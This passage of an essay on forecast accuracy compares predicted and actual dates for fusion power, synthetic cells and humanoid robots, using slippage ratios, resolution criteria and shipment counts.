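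Researchers built the bigger machines, and the best triple product doubled about every two years from the late 1960s to the late 1990s, close to the pace of computer chips. Fusion power rose even faster. Nuclear News (2002), a trade magazine, put the increase at 100 million times in 20 years, or one doubling every nine months, to more than 10 megawatts by the mid-1990s. Some of that was a one-time gain, because experimenters switched from pure deuterium to a far more reactive mixture of deuterium and tritium.

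A forecaster who extended that line in 1995 would have expected fusion output to rise from 10 megawatts to 1,000, the scale of a large power station, by 2000. That increase takes fewer than seven doublings, or about five years. The year 2000 was also the 1980 act's target for putting fusion on the grid. In 2023 JET averaged 11.6 megawatts.

JET's peak Q was 0.67, and no tokamak had beaten the best triple products of the 1990s by the time JET closed at the end of 2023. The earlier doublings of the triple product had come from a series of machines, each larger than the last, and growth flattened when the next one was ITER. A forecaster in 1995 could have anticipated this without knowing why large one-off projects run late, by asking what had produced the earlier doublings and whether anyone had approved and paid for the next step.

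This is the best evidence in the fusion record against simply extending a curve, but it has limits. The physicists who trusted the trend were right that a Q of 1 was achievable, though NIF achieved it by a different method. Its ratio was 0.7 in 2021 and above 1 the next year. The trend also came from short experiments, so it did not account for the materials, the tritium or the cost of a power plant.

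### The dates in late 2026

Money is less scarce than it was. Fusion companies raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, nuclear-news reports. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which came out of MIT in 2018, has raised $4 billion, which it says is about 30 percent of all the capital the industry has attracted, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). That would put the industry's total at about $13 billion, less than a fifth, in today's money, of what ERDA wanted.

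The new companies have named earlier dates than governments did, and some of those dates have already moved. Helion, which investors value at $15.5 billion, said in 2021 that its Polaris prototype would demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024, so the slippage ratio is already at least 1.6. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the company now promises only to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which could mean converting a little of the energy while the machine consumes far more. Helion says "net electricity" was poorly defined and caused confusion, but the term plainly means more electricity out than in, and the new goal is much easier to reach.

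Helion did something similar with Orion, its first power plant, which is supposed to supply Microsoft. Until this year its website said that Orion would be producing electricity by 2028. It now says that the plant will "begin initial operations" in 2028 but does not define that phrase, and an executive has said that full power will not come before 2029 or 2030. Two physicists published papers this year that question whether Helion's approach can work at all. The company replies that its design recovers energy much more efficiently than they assume.

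Commonwealth has slipped less. Its test machine, SPARC, is a compact tokamak with unusually strong magnets, designed for a Q above 10. In 2025 the company planned to turn it on in 2026 and reach a Q of 1 in 2027, according to *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises $863 Million From Google, Nvidia and Others*, an automated news summary from Particle.news. In the summer of 2026 the chief executive said SPARC was roughly 80 percent built and expected construction to finish in early to mid 2027, according to Fusion Energy Base's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises $1 billion*. The start has therefore moved by several months in about a year. Shankland (2026) was more optimistic on the company's blog, writing in August in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* that SPARC would start operating "in coming months".

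SPARC will not generate electricity, but ARC, a 400-megawatt plant planned for Virginia, is meant to. World Nuclear News gives ARC's date as the early 2030s, and Canary Media's *‘It’ll take more’: CFS nets another $1B to chase nuclear fusion dream* gives 2030. In April 2026 Commonwealth became the first fusion company to apply for a grid connection.

The US government now pays fusion companies for reaching agreed milestones, a method it borrowed from NASA's commercial rocket program. Hsu and his co-authors helped design the fusion version at the Department of Energy. The department chose eight companies in May 2023, and negotiating the contracts, mostly over patents and data, took another year. The first big deliverables, an early plant design and a technology roadmap, were due 18 months after the contracts were signed. In September 2026, nearly 28 months after the signing, some companies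 were still finishing these documents, a slippage ratio of about 1.5.

By then Congress had provided $200 million and the companies had received $36.5 million. Hsu and colleagues attributed much of the delay to slow reviews, slow payments and uncertain budgets. Some companies also cut technical milestones from their agreements to keep the government away from their inventions, so a completed milestone can mean quite different things. Commonwealth has passed five, according to its announcement *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity*, and two of them were ARC's early design and roadmap. None of the eight companies has reached a Q of 1. The program's stronger applicants were supposed to show a path to a pilot plant in the early 2030s, while the National Academies had recommended net electricity between 2035 and 2040.

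Researchers' expectations for fusion have varied more than the old joke that it is "always 30 years away" suggests. On average, their published estimates put the first fusion electricity about 19 years away in the early 1990s, 28 in the early 2000s, 28 in the early 2010s and 18 in the early 2020s. These imply dates of 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. The expected date moved later for two decades, then stayed the same over the most recent one. That is a modest sign of progress, although people who write about fusion's arrival tend to believe in it.

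Holdren does not expect a successful commercial reactor before 2050. He worked on fusion for decades and gave up his consulting posts in the field in 1994, so he has less to gain from an early date than a founder does. He says he has not followed the research closely since 2017, before Commonwealth existed. Dittmar (2018), in *The Future of Nuclear Energy*, went further and concluded that commercial fusion will never happen, a forecast that a working plant could disprove but that can never be confirmed.

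The old ratios give a rough check on the new promises. If ARC's "early 2030s" means 2032, the plant is due six years after 2026. Multiplying those six years by 1.7 moves the date to 2036, and multiplying by 2.3 moves it to 2040, which is close to the National Academies' range. Both ratios are minimums, so ARC could come even later or never. They may also be too pessimistic for a company that has money in hand and a machine nearly finished. SPARC's attempt at a Q of 1 will be the first good evidence of whether they are.

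## What was predicted for a cell built from scratch, and what happened?

For decades biologists have been trying to make a living cell from lifeless chemicals. The field has no single accepted definition of a "synthetic cell", according to the National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026), so its forecasts are harder to score than those for fusion. *Building a Synthetic Cell Together* (Giaveri, Abil and colleagues, 2025) gives two definitions. The broader one covers any engineered, cell-sized system that does something lifelike, such as moving or processing signals. The stricter one requires the cell to sustain and copy itself and be able to keep evolving.

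Researchers have taken two routes to a synthetic cell. The top-down route starts with a living bacterium and rewrites its DNA or strips out genes. The bottom-up route combines separate molecules until the mixture behaves like a cell. In *De essentie van leven* (2018), an article in the Dutch science magazine C2W, the biophysicist Marileen Dogterom describes the bottom-up plan as starting with a few modules for basic functions, such as energy production and DNA copying, and adding complexity bit by bit.

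### Craig Venter's dates

In February 2003 the geneticist Craig Venter predicted that within three years his team would make a synthetic genome that could live and replicate inside a cell. Zimmer (2003) reported the prediction in *Science*, along with other biologists' doubts. The longest genome anyone had synthesized was that of the poliovirus, about 7,500 letters of genetic code, and Venter needed hundreds of thousands. His colleague Clyde Hutchison warned that such a long copy was very unlikely to be free of errors. Bernhard Palsson, who models microbes on computers, wondered how anyone would get a new genome to start working in its host, and Venter answered that it might simply happen.

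Both problems turned out to be real. By January 2008 the team had assembled the 582,970 letters of a small bacterium's genome but couldn't get it to run a cell. They had assembled the DNA in yeast, so it lacked the chemical marks that bacteria put on their own DNA, and the host destroyed it as foreign. They learned to add the marks and moved to another bacterium with a genome of 1.08 million letters. The first synthetic version produced no living cells. They tested each of its 11 segments in a genome otherwise made of natural DNA, found that ten worked, and traced the failure to one missing letter in the eleventh. The J. Craig Venter Institute (2010) announced a working cell on May 20, 2010.

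Venter also said he would be "surprised and disappointed" if the team did not succeed in 2008 (Manier, 2008, *Scientists Poised to Create Life*). In August 2009, according to Discover's *Synthetic Life By the Year's End?*, he expected the first synthetic species by December.

| Forecast made | Date given | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| February 2003 | Early 2006 | 2.4 |
| January 2008 | End of 2008 | 2.5 |
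| August 2009 | End of 2009 | About 2 |

Venter's first forecast was for three years and his last for about four months, but each time the work took a little over twice as long as he predicted. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three forecasts are about one event and come from one man with a reputation for big promises. But many people also credited him with helping to finish the human genome three years early, so a forecaster in 2003 had no obvious reason to double his figure.

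Newspapers made the record look worse than it was. The headline of Highfield (2007), *First artificial life 'within months'*, went well beyond what Venter had predicted, and it proved wrong. He had said only that he would attempt to transplant a laboratory-made genome within months, and by January 2008 his team had tried and failed. In October 2007 the *Guardian* reported that an announcement was expected within weeks. When Zimmer (2007), in *Talking to Craig Venter*, checked the story, Venter's institute replied that any announcement was "likely still months away". It came 31 months later.

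The 2010 cell lived and reproduced, but only its DNA was synthetic, and everything else came from an existing bacterium. The team took another six years to cut the genome from 901 genes to 473, and nobody knew what about 30 percent of the remaining genes did. The stripped-down cells divided abnormally, and researchers needed years more to find the seven genes that fixed this, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Biologists still don't have a complete list of the parts a cell needs, even though they can take living cells apart.

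### Forecasts for a cell made of separate molecules

The modern bottom-up approach dates from around 2001, when Jack Szostak, David Bartel and Pier Luigi Luisi published "Synthesizing Life". Stano (2022) treats that paper as a manifesto for the field in *A four-track perspective for bottom-up synthetic cells*. The clearest early forecast came in August 2007, when Borenstein (2007) wrote in an Associated Press article, *Scientists around the world in race to create artificial life*, that experts expected someone to announce life made from scratch within three to ten years, or between 2010 and 2017.

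Mark Bedau, whose company ProtoLife was in the race, listed three hurdles:

- a container that lets the right molecules in
- a genetic system that can reproduce and mutate
- a metabolism that turns food into energy

Szostak thought the container would soon be "not a big problem". He hoped that once it held the right building blocks, evolution would do the rest. He was right about the container, since researchers now routinely make fatty bubbles, but evolution has done much less than he hoped.

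In 2017 six Dutch institutions began a program called BaSyC (Building a Synthetic Cell). According to TU Delft's *Dutch Researchers Join Forces To Build Synthetic Cell* (2017), it had a government grant of almost €19 million and a total budget of more than €25 million. AMOLF's *Dutch researchers join forces to build synthetic cell* describes the aim as a cell with self-sustained growth, transmission of information and division. The program runs until 2027, so its success can't be judged yet, and a funding period isn't quite a forecast. TU Delft's *Building a synthetic cell* describes an autonomous cell as an effort of more than ten years.

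BaSyC is unlikely to finish on time. The University of Groningen's *Creating a simplified form of life* (2024) reported in October 2024 that researchers still had many steps to integrate before they would have a cell that grew and divided on its own. By then the Dutch government had promised €40 million for a ten-year successor, EVOLF, which Medical Delta's *Summit grant for research on creating life from lifeless biomolecules* (2024) describes as an attempt to build a living synthetic cell. *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and lipid biosynthesis* (Restrepo Sierra, Ramirez Gomez and colleagues, 2026), from a Delft team, reports bubbles that copy their own DNA and make membrane material. The bubbles' genome encodes six proteins, and the functions they combine do not include division.

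In *Build-a-Cell* (Frischmon, Sorenson and colleagues, 2021), the international network of the same name set itself the similar target of developing synthetic living cells "within the next decade". Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, a former doctoral student of Szostak's, co-wrote the paper.

### The cell of July 2026

On July 1, 2026, Adamala and her colleague Aaron Engelhart announced SpudCell, a cell that completes a full cycle of growth and division. The preprint appeared the next day. *SpudCell, what is that?*, by Calles, explains in detail how the cell works. Calles, who is chief engineer at b.next, a company in the same field, admires the work but is careful about its limits.

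The cell begins as a fatty bubble filled with DNA, purified proteins, small molecules and ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions. The DNA totals about 90,000 letters in seven rings. It carries the genes for 31 of the 36 proteins in a standard kit for reading DNA and making proteins. It also carries genes for a virus's DNA-copying enzyme and a protein that sits in the membrane. The kit reads the genes and makes the copying enzyme, which then copies the genome.

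To grow, the cell needs a supply of smaller droplets. The researchers fill these with much the same mixture as the cell, without the genome, and attach chemical tags to their surfaces. The cell makes a membrane protein that binds to the tags. The two membranes then fuse, and the cell gains the droplet's contents and membrane.

Cell division had held the field up for years because natural cells split with the help of an internal scaffold, the cytoskeleton, which nobody had managed to rebuild. Adamala avoided the problem with an idea from the biophysicist Reinhard Lipowsky's work. The cell puts another tagged protein on its surface, and the researchers add a linker molecule and a bulky protein, streptavidin, to the liquid outside. The streptavidin sticks to the surface and becomes so crowded that its molecules push one another apart, bending the membrane until a daughter cell pinches off.

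The group ran the cycle up to five times. But in many experiments, the researchers fed the cells for 12 hours and then divided them by forcing them through tiny pores, because this produced more daughter cells. They tested selection by mixing in a variant that makes more of the membrane protein and so feeds faster. After five generations, the variant made up about 60 percent of the population, or 70 percent when food was scarce.

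In Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides*, Szostak said he knew of no other effort that had got so far, and John Glass, who works on the stripped-down bacterium at Venter's institute, expected the result to be a watershed. The physicist Tom Robinson said in Science News' *No, SpudCells aren't alive* that the cell is new because its own DNA controls both growth and division. Robinson has since joined the nonprofit that Adamala helped set up to continue the work.

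Adamala herself says that the cell is not alive, and it lacks a good deal:

- **Ribosomes.** The cell can't make them and gets them ready-made from the bacterium *E. coli*, according to Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?*.
- **Metabolism.** It has no genes for turning food into energy or building blocks, so the droplets and the surrounding liquid have to provide both.
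- **Mutation.** Its copying enzyme is too accurate to produce useful errors. The researchers designed the faster-feeding variant themselves, so they showed selection but not evolution from the cell's own mutations.
- **Orderly inheritance.** The seven DNA rings drift into daughter cells at random. After five generations only about 30 percent of cells had the full set.

If the loss is steady, about one cell in five loses part of its genome at each division, and only about 9 percent would still have the whole genome after ten generations. Engelhart says the cells are already "limping along" after five. He doesn't know whether the cause is lost genes, worn-out ribosomes or something else.

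### One cell, several verdicts

Whether forecasts of a synthetic cell have now come true depends on the resolution criteria, and a good set was written before the cell existed. In June 2025 the research organization RAND posted the question *Will scientists successfully create a synthetic cell from chemically synthesized components* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2025) on its forecasting platform, with a deadline of January 1, 2035. Forecasting closed on July 1, 2026, a day before the preprint appeared. RAND does not score the forecasts, but it wrote out the conditions in full.

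| RAND's condition | The 2026 cell | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Every component is chemically synthesized, and none comes from natural cells | Its ribosomes come from *E. coli* | No |
| It produces and consumes energy | It uses energy-rich molecules that researchers supply | Half |
| It divides and has viable offspring | It divides for about five generations, with help, and most descendants lack part of the genome | Doubtful |
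| It survives and functions in a defined medium under standard conditions | Researchers know every ingredient, but these include supply droplets and streptavidin | Doubtful |
| Scientists can evaluate the published evidence | The group released its data and protocols | Yes |

The answer is no, because all the conditions have to hold. RAND also excludes cell-like structures that lack any of the listed life processes, so this one would not qualify even if the judges were generous about the other conditions.

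University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026) describes the cell as built entirely from "non-living chemical components". That is accurate, because ribosomes aren't alive, but bacteria made the ones in this cell, and RAND requires chemical synthesis.

Venter's 2010 cell also fails RAND's test, which requires a cell to be both alive and built from scratch. It feeds itself, reproduces and survives in an ordinary growth medium, but Venter's team made it by putting new DNA into a natural bacterium. The other team did build its cell from scratch, but that cell isn't alive.

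A looser question could have asked only for a cell, assembled from separate molecules, that copies its genome, grows and divides using proteins encoded in its own DNA. The answer to that question would have been yes in July 2026, eight and a half years before the deadline. If it had also required that researchers supply nothing but food, the answer would still be no, because the streptavidin and the linker are not food.

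The same choice changes how the older forecasts score. In the table, "grows and divides" refers to the looser criterion, and "sustains itself" refers to a cell that meets conditions similar to RAND's.

| Forecast or goal | Date given | Ratio if the cell only has to grow and divide | Ratio if it has to sustain itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the 2007 press report | 2010 to 2017 | 1.9 to 6.3 | At least 1.9 to 6.4 |
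| BaSyC, 2017 | 2027 | 0.9 | Not yet due |
| Build-a-Cell, 2021 | 2031 | 0.5 | Not yet due |

The 2007 forecast has missed its date on both counts. But it predicted only an announcement of life made from scratch. If Venter's cell qualifies, that announcement came after two years and nine months, slightly earlier than the experts expected. This reading is generous, because Bedau's hurdles included building a container and a metabolism, and Venter's team used existing ones.

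The stricter column is closer to what members of the two more recent projects promised, which was self-sustained growth for BaSyC and living cells for Build-a-Cell. The looser criterion makes both goals look early, but that overstates their success. A forecaster who wants a base rate from this field therefore has one clear miss, by a factor of about 2, and two goals that nobody can score fairly. Counting those two as early would make synthetic biology appear to beat its forecasts.

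The looser milestone also arrived sooner than a list of unsolved problems would have suggested. In 2025 Giaveri and colleagues, including Adamala, wrote that the field was still far from doubling a cell's components and that nobody had built controlled machinery for division. A year later Adamala's cell grew and divided, although both statements were still largely true, because the cell takes its components from droplets and splits without a scaffold. Someone who forecasts by counting unsolved steps assumes that researchers must solve each one, but sometimes they find a way around it. Strict criteria such as RAND's exist partly to stop such workarounds from counting.

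### What the Asian roadmap leaves to solve

On May 26, 2026, five weeks before Adamala's announcement, more than 100 scientists from China, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia published a ten-year plan for a synthetic cell. iSynBio's *Asian Scientists Unveil 10-year Roadmap for Building Synthetic Cells* (2026) lists the four unsolved challenges that they identified:

1. Metabolic continuity, which means keeping up the cell's supply of energy and materials.
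2. Ribosome autonomy, or making its own ribosomes.
3. Modular design rules, so that parts from different laboratories work together.
4. Coordination in space and time, so that each process happens where and when the cell needs it.

Adamala's cell leaves all four problems unsolved. The droplets take the place of a metabolism and of ribosome production, her team got the parts to work together by repeated adjustment, and the contents of the cell mix more or less at random.

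The plan's first stage, ProtoCell, runs to about 2031. It calls for a stable bubble with at least 200 genes that makes some of its own key small molecules, with a cell-free system producing at least 90 percent of its proteins. The second stage, AutoCell, runs to about 2036 and calls for ribosomes made from the cell's own genome, at least ten coordinated rounds of growth and division, and evolution under selection.

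These targets are much easier to score than "within the next decade", though the 90 percent target still needs to define whether proteins are counted by number or by weight. Adamala's genome encodes 31 of the 36 proteins in its protein-making kit, or 86 percent. But one of the missing five, EF-Tu, makes up about half of the kit's protein by weight, so the cell can make at most about half by that measure.

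Ribosomes may be the hardest part. Each contains more than 50 proteins as well as RNA, and in bacteria about a third of ribosomes are making parts for other ribosomes. Researchers have reproduced some steps of this process outside cells, but nobody has yet made working ribosomes from scratch. Calles estimates that adding ribosomes and the related RNA may take about 100 more genes, which is more than the 2026 cell has in total.

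If AutoCell takes its full ten years, it will arrive in 2036, after RAND's question has resolved as no. Multiplying the ten years by 1.9, the minimum ratio for the 2007 forecast, moves the date to 2045, but one old forecast is weak evidence for that figure. A shortcut could bring the date forward, as one did for division. The obvious shortcut for ribosomes is to take them from bacteria, but neither RAND's conditions nor the roadmap's second stage allows that.

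## What was predicted for humanoid robots, and what happened?

Developers have nearly always been too optimistic about when humanoid robots would do useful work. Banks and market researchers, by contrast, have tended to underestimate how many robots would ship, and in 2026 the best-known of their forecasts proved far too low within months.

### Promises before Tesla

Honda started work on walking robots in 1986 and in 2000 unveiled ASIMO, a child-sized humanoid that it saw as a step toward a household helper. Japan's industry ministry began its Humanoid Robotics Project in 1998 to develop robots for jobs such as plant maintenance and patient care. These aims mostly had no dates, but South Korea's information ministry predicted in 2007 that every household would have a robot by sometime between 2015 and 2020.

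Japan had a test of robotic plant maintenance in March 2011, when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. The first robots to enter the reactor buildings were PackBots, small tracked machines from the American company iRobot. Honda stopped developing its humanoid robot ASIMO in 2018 and retired it in 2022.

If "robot" means a machine that does general housework, the Korean forecast has a slippage ratio of at least 1.5 using the later date and at least 2.4 using the earlier one. Many Korean homes have a robot vacuum cleaner, so the forecast might be partly right under a looser definition.

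Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who proposed the four time scales, co-founded iRobot and has also spent decades on humanoids, which he started building at MIT in 1992. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he reproduces a slide from his 1998 talks and remarks that it is pretty much the sales pitch humanoid companies use today. His later company, Rethink Robotics, delivered thousands of partial humanoids, with arms and an upper body but no legs, to factories between 2012 and 2018. Some plainly did useful work, including one in Oregon that ran for 35,236 hours, the equivalent of four years without a break, before it was retired in late 2025. Rethink still ran out of money and closed in 2018.

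### Tesla's dates for Optimus

The best-known recent predictions come from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, who announced a humanoid robot, later named Optimus, in August 2021. In 2022 he hoped to sell a version to consumers for less than $20,000 in "three to five years", according to TheBlaze. In April 2024 he told investors that Optimus would be doing useful tasks in Tesla's factories by the end of that year, and that outside customers might be able to buy it by the end of 2025. Tesla then planned to build 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026, according to Longport, but Musk reportedly gave up the 2025 target, mainly because of problems with the robot's hands.

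| Forecast made | Milestone | Date given | Outcome by early December 2026 | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Prototype | 2022 | Shown in September 2022 | 0.8 |
| 2022 | Sales to consumers | 2025 to 2027 | Not reached | At least 1.4 for 2025 |
| April 2024 | Useful work in Tesla's factories | End of 2024 | Not reached by January 2026 | At least 2.5 |
| April 2024 | Sales to other companies | End of 2025 | Not reached, now due in late 2027 | At least 1.5 |
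| Early 2025 | 5,000 robots in a year | 2025 | A few hundred at most | None |
| Early 2025 | 50,000 robots in a year | 2026 | Out of reach | None |
| October 2025 | Start of mass production | End of 2026 | Early production under way | 0.8, or about 1.7 for large-scale production |

The prototype and the first robots from the new production line in Fremont, California, arrived on time. The milestones that required robots to work, or customers to buy them, all slipped. Fusion and synthetic cells have the same split between demonstrations and later stages, though for humanoid robots it appeared within five years at a single company.

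The ratio of 2.5 for factory work counts time only up to January 2026, when Musk acknowledged that Tesla's factories were not yet using Optimus in any material way. Electrek's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarizes a September report that Tesla was building several hundred robots a week, up from a few dozen in the spring. Most went to testing, training and data collection. Those in the factories worked under supervision in tightly controlled areas, running programs written for specific tasks. Musk never wrote down what would count as "useful tasks", so his defenders could say that he reached the milestone during 2026. If supervised robots with fixed programs don't count, the ratio is already at least 3.8.

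Tesla's target of 50,000 robots for 2026 is easier to judge. Managers were aiming for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year, but even 1,000 a week from the start of August would have produced only about 22,000 by the end of December.

In October 2026 Musk postponed deliveries of Optimus outside Tesla to around the end of 2027. According to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026), he said the robot first needed better AI, a settled mechanical design and enough durability not to wear out after a month of use. He agreed with one of his engineers that the hand is the main difficulty, since fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and yet survive constant wear. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) covered the same earnings call, but its headline was about the start of production. Both accounts are accurate,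 but they give very different impressions of how Optimus was doing.

Musk said large-scale production should also come around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*. The end of 2027 is about 14 months from October 2026. Multiplying that by 1.5 and 2.5, the ratios for Tesla's two April 2024 forecasts, gives a first outside delivery between the summer of 2028 and the autumn of 2029. Both ratios are minimums, but they may still be too high for this forecast because they come from a period when Tesla had no production line.

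### Figure, 1X and Agility

Of the three other Western developers that attract much of the attention, two have a better claim than Tesla to having put a humanoid to work. Agility Robotics said in November 2025 that its robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic totes at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, which pays for the service. In the same month Figure AI said that its robots, doing a single job at a BMW plant in South Carolina, had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds.

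These are the companies' own figures, and both describe a few robots repeating one task. They are enough to show that humanoids have done some useful work, but not that a humanoid can be a general worker. A month later Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, told the *Wall Street Journal* that his company was still working out how to "make a humanoid robot that does useful work", in a passage Brooks quotes.

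1X, a company with Norwegian roots, took orders for a home robot called NEO in 2025 and planned to have remote operators help with chores the robot could not do alone. Longport reports that 1X also announced a deal with the investment firm EQT Ventures, promising to supply 10,000 of the robots to factories and warehouses.

Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Fortune (2026). Lambert judged in October 2026 that the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Hyundai's Boston Dynamics looked at least as far along as Tesla, and that every company in the field faced the same three problems.

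### How many robots shipped

Goldman Sachs first forecast a small market for humanoid robots. A year later, in *Humanoid Robot* (Du and Isayama, 2024), it raised its forecast for 2035 fourfold, to 1.4 million robots. The analysts said that AI had improved faster than they expected and that parts costs had fallen by about 40 percent in a year, compared with the 15 to 20 percent they had assumed. They thought factory use could start to pay between 2024 and 2027 and consumer use between 2028 and 2031.

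Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of 2026 humanoid shipments by Chinese makers from 14,000 at the start of the year to 28,000 in January and 50,000 in June, according to The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026). Chinese makers had delivered about 14,000 in 2025, so the first forecast implied no growth.

Recorded shipments have since passed both earlier figures. The research firm Counterpoint recorded more than 16,000 shipments worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If Chinese makers accounted for 80 percent of the nine-month total, they shipped about 30,000 robots by the end of September. The comparison is rough because Morgan Stanley leaves out prototypes and robots that makers keep for themselves.

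Goldman made a better forecast in February 2026, when it expected 51,000 humanoid robots to ship worldwide that year, according to iTiger's *Goldman Sachs on "Spring Festival Gala Robots"*. By Counterpoint's count, reaching that total would take about 13,000 shipments in the last quarter, fewer than in the third, so the forecast will probably be about right or slightly low.

A likely reason the forecasts were too low is that analysts had little past data to extrapolate from and did not expect shipments to triple or quadruple in a year. Promoters' bias cannot explain the error. Goldman warns its readers that it seeks business from the companies it covers, but such a conflict of interest would normally raise its forecasts.

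It is also unclear how many robots there are. The estimates for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two.

| Who counted | What they counted | Robots, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | World | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | World | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | World | Nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers | Over 30,000 |
| Chinese industry group headed by Zhang Feng | Chinese makers | Over 40,000 |

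ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three of these figures, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives the IDC figure. The highest comes from *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026), which warns that the group did not disclose how it counted. Using 40,000 as the outcome would be unwise because three research firms found about half as many.

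Counts of humanoid robots differ partly because some measure robots made, while others measure robots shipped or sold. The Chinese company Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025 and shipped 5,511, but booked sales of only 5,215 because some customers had not yet accepted their robots. Estimates for the whole industry in 2025 range from Omdia's 13,000 shipments to the 16,000 installations in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Anyone betting on shipments therefore needs resolution criteria that specify the year and whose count will be used.

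The growth is real on any of these counts. Smart Analytics Global has shipments multiplying by 3.7 in a year and IDC by 5.3.

Forecasts for 2030 are now much higher. Goldman Sachs's 2024 research had a base case of more than 250,000 shipments that year. IDC (2026) expects more than 510,000, and Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 from China alone. These forecasts can't be checked yet, but some founders have predicted far more than even the optimistic analysts. Brooks mentions the chief executive of a humanoid company who predicted robots in 10 percent of US households by 2030, which would take around 13 million robots.

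### Who buys them

Most buyers are not using the robots to replace workers. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that more than 60 percent of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, performance, data production and research. About 19 percent went to service and guidance, such as greeting visitors or fetching items in unstaffed pharmacies. Manufacturing took 13 percent, and warehouses and logistics took 5 percent. That means about 4,000 of some 22,000 robots went to factories and warehouses, many of them for pilot projects.

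IDC likewise put more than 85 percent of 2025 deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Smart Analytics Global, however, found that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50 percent a year earlier (TechNode, 2026). TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* quotes the firm's founder calling this shift as important as the growth itself. Counterpoint's service, factory and logistics robots add up to only 37 percent. Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global probably classify some robots differently, such as those that perform for paying audiences or collect data for a company.

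Companies buy some humanoid robots to collect training data. To train a robot foundation model, a large neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements, they need recordings of robots doing tasks. They often get these by teleoperation, in which a person steers each robot through a task repeatedly. A company that buys 500 humanoids for this purpose is using them more like laboratory equipment, and the purchase shows that it expects later robots to be useful.

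Robots that perform for the public are harder to judge. Customers repeatedly pay to rent dancing robots for shopping centers and get what they paid for, so these robots are deployed in the ordinary sense. Much of the third quarter's growth came from shops, theme parks and other public places, according to DIGITIMES. But these customers are paying for spectacle, and interest in a novelty can fade. Performing is also weak evidence of whether a robot could pack a box.

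There are other reasons to doubt that sales reflect usefulness. The Chinese government has made robots a national priority, told local governments to offer startups cheap land, and pressed banks to lend on easy terms. The Next Web cites one survey of the market in which only a minority of buyers were satisfied.

Some makers do earn money. Unitree made a net profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), though Unitree also sells four-legged robots. AgiBot, which shipped the most humanoids, has placed groups of its G2 robots on production lines for electronics and car parts. The share going to factories is small but rising, and if the market quadruples each year, even a small share will soon be a lot of robots. Shipments are evidence that makers can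 build humanoids in quantity and that people will pay for them. Evidence that the robots do useful work would require data on hours worked, failures and how often a person took over.

### Running came early

Some physical abilities arrived earlier than expected, including the 5 km race in the 2016 survey. In April 2026, a robot in Beijing beat the human half-marathon record, finishing in less than an hour. A year earlier, the winner of the city's first half marathon for humanoids took about two hours and 40 minutes.

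Dancing and acrobatics improved quickly too. After Chinese humanoids performed on television at the 2026 Lunar New Year, Goldman's analysts saw substantial progress in hardware and whole-body control, but noted that choreographed routines make it hard to judge the robots' AI. Musk has made the same complaint about his rivals' demonstrations.

Running and dancing require little handling of objects, which helps explain why the two kinds of forecast missed in opposite directions. Robots that move well but handle objects poorly are good enough for entertainers and researchers, who could buy them in large numbers while manufacturers waited.

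### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Few people have kept a public record of dated robot predictions as long as Brooks has. On January 1, 2018, he published a list of predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review it every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Each prediction takes one of three forms:

- **No earlier than** a given year.
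- **By** a given year.
- **Not in my lifetime**, meaning not before 2050.

He leaves the original wording unchanged and, once a date has passed, marks it as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In 2025 he added a category for things that seem to have arrived but are not what companies promised, such as robotaxis that still depend on remote staff.

In mid-2026 he published *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, which settles several predictions early, two of them about robots. The table lists his main robot predictions and their status in that post.

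| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks's view in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that carries a package from a vehicle into a house | 2025 | Still no plausible demonstration |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | Still none |
| The package robot in real use | 2028 | Called correct 18 months early |
| A robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | Called correct 18 months early |
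| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030, and by 2040 | Open |
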